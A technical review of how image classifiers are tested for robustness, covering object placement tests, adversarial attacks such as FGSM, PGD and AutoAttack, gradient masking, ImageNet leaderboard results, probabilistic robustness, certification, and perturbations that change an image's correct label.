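In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) moved the object within the scene. They cut out the rectangle around each labelled object in ImageNet's validation images and filled the hole by inpainting, which uses a model to generate plausible content. They then shrank the rectangle to a square 56, 84 or 112 pixels wide and pasted it back in either the centre or the top right corner. The finished images were 224 pixels wide, so the largest square filled a quarter of the image and the smallest a sixteenth, whereas ImageNet's objects fill about half of the image on average.

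| Model | Unaltered (%) | 112 pixels, centre (%) | 112 pixels, corner (%) | 56 pixels, centre (%) | 56 pixels, corner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 85.9 | 79.8 | 76.5 | 59.6 | 50.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.2 | 72.4 | 70.2 | 45.8 | 36.7 |
| ViT-Base | 81.9 | 71.3 | 70.5 | 44.8 | 39.4 |
| Hiera-Base | 84.5 | 74.1 | 69.3 | 49.5 | 34.3 |

Object size affected accuracy more than position did for all four models, and position mattered more when the object was small. The two vision transformers, ViT-Base and Hiera-Base, had the smallest and largest losses when a small object was moved into the corner, so network type alone doesn't determine how sensitive a model is to position. Heavier data augmentation raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on small objects both at the centre and in the corner, but widened the gap between the two from 6 to 11 points.

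The effect of position is easier to interpret than the effect of size. Shrinking an object to 56 pixels removes detail that may be needed to tell one breed of dog from another, and the pasted rectangle has visible edges and includes some of the old background. Those flaws are present in both the centre and the corner, so they can't by themselves explain the difference between the two positions. But the researchers tried only one corner. SI-Score, a 2021 dataset they cite as closely related, also varied the object's rotation.

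*Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) applies a similar test to vision-language models. It arranges nine pictures in a three-by-three grid and asks the model whether any of them matches a caption. It then moves the matching picture from cell to cell, which should never change the answer.

In the tests in the table above, each object keeps its original surroundings, which can help the classifier. A small fish in the corner, for example, still has water behind it. When Fatima and colleagues pasted the objects onto unrelated backgrounds, ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy on the smallest centred objects fell from 59.6% to 20.2%.

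## Testing with adversarial changes

An adversarial test measures how often a classifier is still right under the most harmful change the tester can find for each image. The grid search used for rotations and shifts is impractical when every pixel value may change, so the tester needs a more selective search, usually one that uses information from inside the classifier. The score depends on which changes the tester allows and how well the tester searches them. Many published defences looked robust only because they were tested with a weak search.

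### Norm, budget and knowledge

The threat model for pixel changes consists of a norm to measure the size of a change, a budget that limits the size, and a statement of what the search may know about the classifier. The two usual norms are L-infinity, the largest change to any single value, and L2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L-infinity budget therefore limits each value separately, while an L2 budget limits the total. Papers usually scale pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, and the standard L-infinity budget for ImageNet is 4/255, or four steps on the scale from 0 to 255. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ values. If every one of them changes by the full 4/255, the L2 size of the change is

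$$\frac{4}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.0157 \times 388 \approx 6.1$$

Every change within the L-infinity budget therefore has an L2 size of at most 6.1, but an L2 budget of that size also permits larger changes to individual values. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use an L2 budget of 3.0 for ImageNet. This is enough to change every value by slightly less than 2/255, or to change nine values from 0 to 1 (because $\sqrt{9} = 3$), which can turn three black pixels white. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids, so scores under the two are not comparable. Some tests use the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, or the L0 norm, which counts how many values change.

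A white-box search can use the classifier's internal calculations, while a black-box search can use only its outputs. White-box access is standard for measuring robust accuracy, since a defence that depends on secrecy may stop working once its details leak.

If a classifier is right on 780 of 1,000 originals and the search succeeds on 180 of those, its robust accuracy is 60%.

### From the first searches to projected gradient descent

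Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make a classifier $f$ give a chosen wrong answer $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

where $m$ is the number of pixel values. Trying random changes near the image is inefficient, because the harmful ones are sparse, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) recounts. The exact problem is also too hard to solve for a neural network. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the answer with a penalty and minimised

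$$c\,\|r\| + \text{loss}(x+r,\, l)$$

where the loss is small if the network favours answer $l$. A large $c$ keeps the change small but may leave the answer as it was, so the search tries several values and keeps the smallest change that works. On ImageNet, people could not see the difference between the original and altered images. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with other designs or other training data, so an attacker may not need access to the network under attack.

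This search was slow. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced it with a single step, which is easiest to follow on a linear classifier. Suppose an image has three grey pixels, and the classifier computes the score $2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3 - 0.5$. It labels the image "surfboard" if the score is positive and "kite" if negative. The L-infinity budget is 0.1.

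| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −3 | 1 | |
| Original image | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Change | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Altered image | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

To lower the score as much as possible, the tester moves every pixel by the full budget, down if its weight is positive and up if it is negative. The score falls by the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, here $0.1 \times (2+3+1) = 0.6$, and the answer becomes "kite". A budget of just over 0.05 would have been enough. If the tester had moved each pixel by 0.1 in a random direction, only two of the eight possible combinations of directions would have changed the answer.

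The advantage of adversarial changes over random ones grows with the size of the image. If $n$ weights all have magnitude $w$, the best adversarial change within budget $\epsilon$ moves the score by $\epsilon w n$. Random changes typically move it by only $\epsilon w \sqrt{n}$ because their effects mostly cancel out. For an image with 150,528 values, the ratio is $\sqrt{n} \approx 388$. This is why a classifier can withstand visible noise but fail on an adversarial change too small to see.

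When the limit is on the L2 size of the change, the best step is proportional to the weights instead of their signs. The change in the table has an L2 size of 0.173. A change of the same size in proportion to the weights would lower the score by 0.65 instead of 0.6, because more of it goes to the second pixel, which has the largest weight.

A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but its gradient plays the same role. If $L(x,y)$ is the network's loss on image $x$ with correct label $y$, the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the effect of a tiny change in each value. The one-step method, known as the fast gradient sign method, is

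$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

This treats the network as linear between $x$ and $x'$, which it isn't. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more departures from linearity along the direction of this step than along random directions. A gradient computed at the original image may therefore point the wrong way by the end of the step.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

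1. Start at the original image or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Bring any value that has gone too far back to within $\epsilon$ of the original, and keep all values between 0 and 1. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, perhaps 100 times, and check whether the answer is now wrong.

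As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

In the three-pixel example with $\alpha = 0.04$ and no random start, the first pixel goes from 0.60 to 0.56, 0.52 and 0.48, and the projection returns it to 0.50. PGD ends at the same image as the single step because the gradient of a linear classifier never changes direction. In a deep network, the gradient's direction changes as the image changes, and PGD can adjust each step accordingly.

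The same search is also the basis of the main defence. Adversarial training looks for a harmful change to each training image and trains the network on the altered version:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measured the effect on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. With standard training it was right on 94.9% of the unaltered images and on none after a 20-step PGD search. With adversarial training it was right on 83.8% and 49.5%, but each pass through the training images took 30 seconds instead of 3.

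### Why a weak search overstates robustness

If the search finds no harmful change to an image, either none exists within the budget or the search missed it. Both cases count as successes in the classifier's score.

A defence can make a gradient search fail without removing the harmful changes, a problem researchers call gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. Suppose the three-pixel classifier first rounds every value to one decimal place. A tiny change in a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But rounding does not change the altered image in the table, with values 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and the classifier still labels it "kite". A tester can find this image by searching on a copy of the classifier without the rounding step.

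Researchers have repeatedly found published defences much weaker than they first appeared. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that defensive distillation, an early defence, gave little protection against stronger attacks, meaning procedures that search for adversarial examples. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review, describes later cases. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from a single conference. In 2025 Kassis and colleagues broke diffusion purification, which uses an image-generating model to clean up each image before classification. Earlier tests of this defence had computed the gradients through the generator incorrectly and tried too few of its random outputs.

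*PRBench* reports results for a CIFAR-10 network whose measured accuracy depended heavily on the choice of attack. The network, trained to reduce its worst losses under random noise, had 41.8% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD, 33.5% under 20 steps, and 0% under an attack of the kind Carlini and Wagner developed.

In 2020 Croce and Hein proposed a standard set of attacks, AutoAttack, so that defenders would no longer choose and tune their own. It runs four attacks in turn:

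- PGD with automatic step sizes, increasing the usual training loss
- the same search with a loss based on the gaps between the highest class scores, which still gives a useful gradient when the network is extremely confident
- Fast Adaptive Boundary, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class
- Square Attack, which alters random square patches, keeps the alterations that help, and uses no gradients

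An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail. Square Attack is included partly to detect masked gradients, since rounding and similar tricks do not stop it. Talluri reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than previously reported for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

AutoAttack stops testing an image once an attack succeeds, so robust models take longest to test. In Scionis and colleagues' L-infinity tests on CIFAR-10, it needed an average of 192 passes per image for a model that failed on every image and 6,691 for one with 67.8% robust accuracy.

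Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Talluri reports that an attack by Guo and colleagues beat it on 16 of 20 defended models. For an unusual defence, the tester should design an attack around its mechanism. Raising the L-infinity budget to 0.5 is a simple check for a failing search. Any image can then be turned into the same uniform grey, so a classifier that gives identical images the same answer can be right on at most one in 1,000 of ImageNet's validation images. A much higher reported score means that the search is missing harmful changes.

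### Scores on ImageNet

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for 21 adversarially trained ImageNet models, most of them from RobustBench. All the scores use the same 1,000 validation images and an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The table shows eight of the models.

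| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD, 100 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) | PGD minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 74.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 | 2.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 71.0 | 46.5 | 42.2 | 4.3 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 69.6 | 48.4 | 42.4 | 6.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T, modified | 73.4 | 55.1 | 50.1 | 5.0 |
| ViT-B, modified | 76.8 | 57.9 | 56.0 | 1.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L, modified | 78.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 1.1 |
| Swin-L, ARES version | 79.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 | 1.6 |
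| Swin-L, MIMIR version | 79.0 | 64.4 | 61.4 | 3.0 |

PGD overstates robust accuracy for all 21 models, by 1.1 to 6.0 points. The amount varies enough to change the order of some closely ranked models. WideResNet-50-2 scores higher than XCiT-S12 under PGD but lower under AutoAttack, and the two versions of Swin-L also change places. One point is only ten images here, so differences this small are weak evidence in any case. Across the 17 models that Reznik and colleagues compared statistically, the PGD and AutoAttack rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.994. For these models, a long PGD search is good enough for a rough ranking, but the accuracies it gives are too high.

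The drop from clean to robust accuracy is much larger. The ARES version of Swin-L loses 17.4 points under AutoAttack, so the attacks succeed on more than a fifth of the images it classified correctly before the attack. ResNet-101 loses 28.8 points, or two fifths of its correct answers.

These models also lose some accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with networks trained in the ordinary way. The last two columns show how far the robust models' average accuracy on unaltered images falls below that of an ordinary network with the same or a similar design, and below that of the best ordinary network of any design.

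| Images and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Mean robust accuracy (%) | Points below similar network | Points below best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

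The comparison with similar networks better measures how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary networks also differ in size and design. On ImageNet, Bunzel could match all 30 designs exactly, but for several common designs he used the ordinary network's score from its original training recipe. Newer recipes add several points, as ResNet-50's rise from 76.1% to 80.7% shows, so 8.5 points may understate the drop for robust models that also had modern training.

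The top ImageNet model in *VanillaBench* is another Swin-L, with 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy. The best ordinary network reaches 91.0% on clean images. RobustBench's newest entries date from 2024, so its scores are little help in judging defences developed since.

It is tempting to expect larger training sets to solve the problem. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the percentage of originally correct answers that become wrong. Each tenfold increase in training data went with a fall of 3.2 points. But models with more data also tend to be larger, and a formula with both factors gave

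$$\text{attack success rate} = -0.46\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters}) + 137.67$$

By this formula, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images at a fixed model size lowers the success rate by only two points. However, the effects of dataset size and model size are hard to separate with 36 models. Despite the paper's title, the result also provides little evidence about worst-case robustness. The "attacks" were colour changes, geometric masks, pasted objects, ImageNet-C corruptions and artistic renditions, which had no size limit and did not use gradients. In this report's terms, they are closer to corruption tests than to adversarial ones.

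### Other budgets and other norms

A leaderboard with one budget gives only one point on the curve of robust accuracy against budget. To draw the whole curve, the tester can look for the smallest change to each image that makes the classifier wrong, as Szegedy and colleagues did. If $d(x)$ is the size of the smallest change found for image $x$, and $d(x) = 0$ for images the classifier already gets wrong, then the robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is the share of images with $d(x) > \epsilon$.

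For example, suppose that the distances for five images, in units of 1/255, are 0, 1, 3, 5 and 9 for one classifier and 0, 0, 4.5, 5 and 6 for another. The standard budget of 4 favours the second, while the first does better on clean images and at a budget of 8:

| Budget (units of 1/255) | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 4/5 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| 4 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
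| 8 | 1/5 | 0/5 |

Scionis and colleagues found similar changes in ranking among real models. As the L-infinity budget varied, each of their ten ImageNet models moved at least two places. Only one pair of curves crossed above 4/255, so most of these changes evidently happen at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy matters more.

To measure the distances, they combined several minimum-norm attacks and divided a fixed number of passes among them according to how much each one helped on 17 models. They then tested the combination on 13 other models. With 12,000 passes per image and L2 budgets, it was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 and lowered the measured robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points. At the standard L-infinity budgets, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points. The combination uses only gradient attacks, so it isn't suitable for defences that mask gradients.

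Robustness under one norm often fails to carry over to another. One ImageNet model, trained for an L-infinity budget of 4/255, had 53.9% robust accuracy at that budget but only 15.5% at an L2 budget of 3.0. AutoAttack overestimated the L2 figure at 20.3%. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under L-infinity was in the bottom half under the other three norms.

### Small norms and real attackers

Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 to security tests that allow only changes with a small norm, because real attackers seldom have to keep their changes that small. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past an automatic filter can crop it, recolour it or add a border, as long as people can still understand it. A surfer hiding from a beach camera could cover the board with a towel. Talluri makes a similar complaint about tests with a single norm, and cites MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark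 that tested 16 models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Under the most harmful combination, the models did worse than random guessing.

The usual reply is that a precise budget makes results comparable. Two laboratories can test the same model at 4/255 and should get nearly the same answer, and a third that finds a better attack can show that both overestimated the model's robustness. A rule that allowed any change that left the image recognisable to people would require someone to judge each altered image, and attackers and defenders would disagree about the difficult cases. AutoAttack could correct dozens of published scores only because those scores came with exact budgets.

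Robust accuracy at a small budget is also an upper limit on a model's accuracy against any attacker who can make every change within that budget and others besides. A model that scores 62% at 4/255, for example, can score at most 62% against such an attacker. A low score is therefore enough to reject a model for such a use, but no score is high enough to approve one. The limit holds only if the attacker controls the pixel values, as someone uploading a file does. The surfer with the towel does not control them, so the score sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on accuracy for the beach camera.

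### Robust accuracy as a sign of general reliability

Many readers with no attacker in mind take a robustness score as a sign that the classifier has learned to recognise objects more as people do and will be reliable elsewhere. Reznik and colleagues tested part of this idea. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one might answer "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two answers, with ten people judging each picture.

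The four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The average of 50% follows from the design, since the human votes must be split between two classifiers that always disagree, but the design doesn't explain why none of the four was clearly better than its rivals. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% agreement between people, and there was no sign that the more robust models agreed more often. The pictures were unusual, and most were probably far outside the small region around each photograph that adversarial training covers. The result is therefore compatible with the models' robust accuracy, but it is evidence against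 treating that accuracy as a measure of human-like recognition.

Training against small pixel changes did not help with worst-case rotations, which is another reason for caution. A later section covers whether robust accuracy predicts accuracy on new photographs.

### Counting harmful changes instead of finding one

For ordinary use, it may matter more how common the harmful changes are than whether one exists. Probabilistic robustness measures this for each image. In Zhang and colleagues' definition,

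$$PR(x,\gamma) = P_{\delta}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

where $\delta$ is a random change of size at most $\gamma$, drawn from a stated distribution. The tester estimates the probability by sampling. For example, 299 random changes without a single error are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate for that image is below 1%. The tester can then report the average over all images, or the share of images whose error rate is below a chosen limit. The second figure is stricter, because a few fragile images cannot hide behind many stable ones.

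*PRBench* applies this to 229 trained models. The table shows four versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, tested with random changes drawn uniformly from an L-infinity range.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Random changes up to 0.03 (%) | Random changes up to 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 61.7 |
| With random noise | 94.2 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 82.3 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.8 | 46.3 | 99.6 | 96.6 |
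| AT-PR | 86.4 | 44.0 | 99.7 | 97.0 |

The two kinds of robustness can differ greatly. The standard network withstands 97.6% of small random changes, but AutoAttack finds a harmful change for every image. AT-PR is a form of adversarial training that searches for the harmful change surrounded by the largest region of other harmful changes. It does well in every column but takes more than five times as long as ordinary adversarial training.

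Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. However, their percentages for random changes cover only the images that each network originally classified correctly. Multiplying these percentages by clean accuracy gives a lower bound on accuracy across all images. For random changes up to 0.03, the lower bound is 92.6% for the standard network, 93.3% for the network trained with noise and 83.5% for the adversarially trained network. For changes up to 0.1, the adversarially trained network has the highest lower bound, at 81.0%, compared with 77.5% for the network trained with noise and 58.5% for the standard network. Someone who expects only faint noise and no attacker would do better with the standard network or the one trained with noise.

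### Guarantees

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no change within the budget can alter the answer. Randomised smoothing, which Talluri credits to Cohen and colleagues, classifies many copies of an image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and returns the most frequent answer. If that answer has probability at least $p > 1/2$, no change with an L2 size below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter it, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the guaranteed radius is about 1.16. Covering every change within 4/255 on a full-sized image would require a radius of 6.1. Because $p$ is estimated from samples, the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, and it applies to the smoothed classifier, which may be less accurate than the original.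 Other methods analyse the network's calculations directly, but they depend on correct software, and Talluri notes that the SoundnessBench benchmark revealed bugs in three established verification programs.

*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves a limit on how robust any classifier can be across all possible images of a given size. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 levels per value, the paper's formula implies that an L2 change of about 6.3 can alter the answer for more than 99% of the images in any class that contains no more than half of all possible images. Nearly all possible images look like random static, so the theorem doesn't limit robust accuracy on photographs. But it applies to people as much as to networks. Dai and Gifford point out that a line drawing differs from a blank page in only a small share of its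 pixels, yet has a meaning that the blank page lacks. The size of a change is therefore only a proxy for whether people would notice it.

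## Small changes that alter the correct answer

A perturbation test scores a classifier on whether it keeps its answer, so the score is wrong if the change has made a different answer correct. For example, moving a few strokes can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 without exceeding the budget of a standard adversarial test. The test then counts a classifier as robust if it still answers "3" and marks the correct answer, "5", as an error.

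### Too much sensitivity and too much invariance

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, distinguish two opposite failures. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's answer and $O(x)$ the answer people would give, and suppose that the two agree on the original image $x$. For an altered image $x'$,

$$\text{too much sensitivity:}\quad f(x') \neq f(x), \quad O(x') = O(x)$$

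$$\text{too much invariance:}\quad f(x') = f(x), \quad O(x') \neq O(x)$$

Ordinary adversarial examples exploit the first failure. An image that exploits the second is an invariance-based adversarial example.

Jacobsen and colleagues produced such images by building an ImageNet classifier that can run in reverse. It turns a picture's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, but uses only 1,000 of them to choose a class. The researchers combined those 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second photograph but received exactly the same class probabilities as the first. The network's error rate was 29.5%, about the same as ResNet-18's. A gradient search produced similar failures in an ordinary ResNet-152.

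These changes had no size limit, so any photograph of a kite that a classifier labels "surfboard" would count as an altered surfboard. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) therefore add the condition $\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon$ and require that people can still recognise the altered image as one of the classes.

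A classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust to every perturbation, as Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Their more realistic example is a network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, that first rounds every pixel to black (0) or white (1). If someone adds the missing strokes of a 4 in dark grey (0.4) to a white 1 on a black background, people can see the 4, but rounding erases the new strokes, so the network receives the original 1. Rounding also erases most adversarial noise, so the network still does well on a standard robustness test.

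### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program to make small changes to an image of a digit that change its correct label. For example, to alter an 8, it searched the training images of all other digits for the closest match, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of shape or size. If the match was a 3, the program marked the pixels where the two images differed substantially, grouped them into clusters, and tried changing only some of the clusters. It used an image generator to estimate which result looked most like a 3. The successful alterations changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

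That version used the L0 norm, which counts changed pixels. For the L-infinity norm, the program moved each pixel towards the matching digit by at most 0.3 or 0.4. A limit of 0.4 allows very large changes, since a black background can rise to 0.4 and a white stroke can fall to 0.6. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original. Everyone gave the same label on 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

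| Who made the change | Budget | Digits with a new label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Program | L0 | 55 |
| Program | L-infinity, 0.3 | 21 |
| Researcher | L-infinity, 0.3 | 26 |
| Program | L-infinity, 0.4 | 37 |
| Researcher | L-infinity, 0.4 | 88 |

The next table shows each network's robust accuracy, scored as usual against the original labels, and how often the network gave the new label to images that the program had successfully altered.

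| Network | Robust accuracy at 0.3 (%) | Agreement with new labels at 0.3 (%) | Robust accuracy at 0.4 (%) | Agreement with new labels at 0.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0 | 33 | 0 | 51 |
| ABS | 8 | 14 | 0 | 18 |
| Binary-ABS | 77 | 0 | 60 | 8 |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity 0.3 | 92 | 0 | 7 | 16 |

ABS and Binary-ABS are defences designed for MNIST. The two networks with the highest robust accuracy at 0.3 never gave the new label. The samples are small. The program succeeded on only 21 images at 0.3, so the undefended network's 33% is seven images. The undefended network got the other two thirds wrong, so defences are not the only cause of excessive invariance. But every defended network did worse than the undefended one, including on the images altered under the L0 norm.

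These networks also differ in design, so Tramèr and colleagues trained similar networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the network agreed with people on the altered digits. Training also did harm at budgets where it gave little protection. At a budget of 0.3, a network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy, yet it did worse than the undefended network on digits whose labels had changed.

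A certificate proves that no change within the budget can alter the classifier's answer. The proof can be correct and still not help when the right answer changes, because it counts the original label as right throughout the budget. One network had a certified accuracy of at least 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on 63%. On the handmade images, it agreed with people on 12%. A classifier that always repeated the original label would get the same two scores, because people gave new labels to 37% and 88% of the images.

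In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) found the same trade-off using the handmade digits. Adversarial training raised their network's robust accuracy from 0% to 88.9% but lowered its accuracy on digits with new labels from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of adversarial example at once was a compromise, giving 79.0% robust accuracy and 71.0% on the digits with new labels, both below the best result on each test.

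### Features that are too robust

It may seem odd that a network can learn to ignore such large changes and still classify ordinary digits correctly. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model. Let $z$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and give each input two features:

$$x_1 = \frac{z}{2}, \qquad x_2 = \begin{cases} z & \text{with probability } \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right) \\ -z & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

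The correct answer is always the sign of $x_1$. The model represents the real world with a large $k$. With $k = 100$, $x_2$ has the same sign as $x_1$ only 50.5% of the time, so it is almost useless for predicting the answer. Dataset makers leave out unusual cases, so the model represents a dataset with a $k$ close to 1. With $k = 1.02$, the two signs match 99% of the time.

A classifier that uses only $x_2$ is therefore right on about 99% of the dataset. Since $x_2$ is always $+1$ or $-1$, no change smaller than 1 can flip its sign, so the classifier also has 99% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.99. But a change of just over 0.5 to $x_1$ reverses the correct answer, and the classifier does not react to it at all. (The full model also has many weak features, which explain why an ordinary classifier is vulnerable to tiny changes.)

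In MNIST, the number of bright pixels plays a similar role. It should be a weak predictor of whether a digit is an 8, but in this dataset it is a fairly good one, and a change of 0.4 per pixel barely affects it. The digits are also centred and upright, which leaves gaps between the classes. Without these gaps, the training set could contain a 3 and a 5 within 0.4 per pixel of each other, and no network could label both correctly while ignoring every change of that size.

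If a misleading feature is known, varying it during training should make the network rely on it less. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training. The networks' answers then matched people's more often, but networks trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

### Why one budget cannot fit every image

Let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives image $x$ a new correct label. A budget above $\epsilon^*(x)$ includes changes that should alter the classifier's answer. Lowering the budget below $\epsilon^*(x)$ removes these, but it also excludes larger changes that don't change the correct label and may still fool the classifier.

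Suppose a surfboard far out at sea is 15 pixels long and 4 wide, and each of its colour values differs from the water's by 0.2. Painting it over with water changes $15 \times 4 \times 3 = 180$ values, so the change has an L2 size of $0.2\sqrt{180} \approx 2.7$. This is within the budget of 3.0 that Scionis and colleagues used for ImageNet, even though it removes the surfboard. Brightening the whole 224 by 224 image by 0.05 has an L2 size of 19.4, about seven times as large, and leaves the surfboard visible. If the surfboard were ten times as long and ten times as wide, painting it over would have an L2 size of 27. So even for the small surfboard, no L2 budget can separate the harmless changes from the important ones, and for the large surfboard the smallest important change is ten times as large.

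Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph. The change had an L2 size of 19, and random noise of the same size was imperceptible.

A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as classification itself. Anyone who had one could classify every image correctly by storing a single example of each class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example.

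### How much of this applies to photographs

The strongest evidence comes from MNIST, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because it was the only dataset on which networks had become robust to large changes. In the usual L-infinity tests, the MNIST budget of 0.3 is about 76 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with 8 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. The earlier results they cite for natural images also used budgets larger than the usual 8 and 4. A change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, and one of 25/255 can reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10.

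Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that changes within the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 can alter an image's correct label. They had trained a network with 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, and their projections suggested that accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling. To find out why, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered images on which the network had failed. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network.

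Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.5%. If people would have recognised all the images the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%. Three raters from the research team are too few to estimate these figures precisely, and the match with the projected limit may be partly luck. Even if the figures are accurate, invalid images explain only 28% of the network's failures. People could still recognise the other 1,902 images, so most of the network's errors were real.

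Label changes are likely to matter more as networks improve. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) compares image changes designed to fool ordinary networks with those designed to fool adversarially trained ones. Small changes of the first kind had little effect on people. With the second kind, at an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. That budget is ten times the 3.0 mentioned above, so the result doesn't show that standard ImageNet tests are invalid. Bartoldson and colleagues leave open how often labels change in those tests. Small changes can also add an object, as when Dai and Gifford overlaid a faint parachute on a photograph. They conclude that a classifier that sees as people do should not be robust to every small change.

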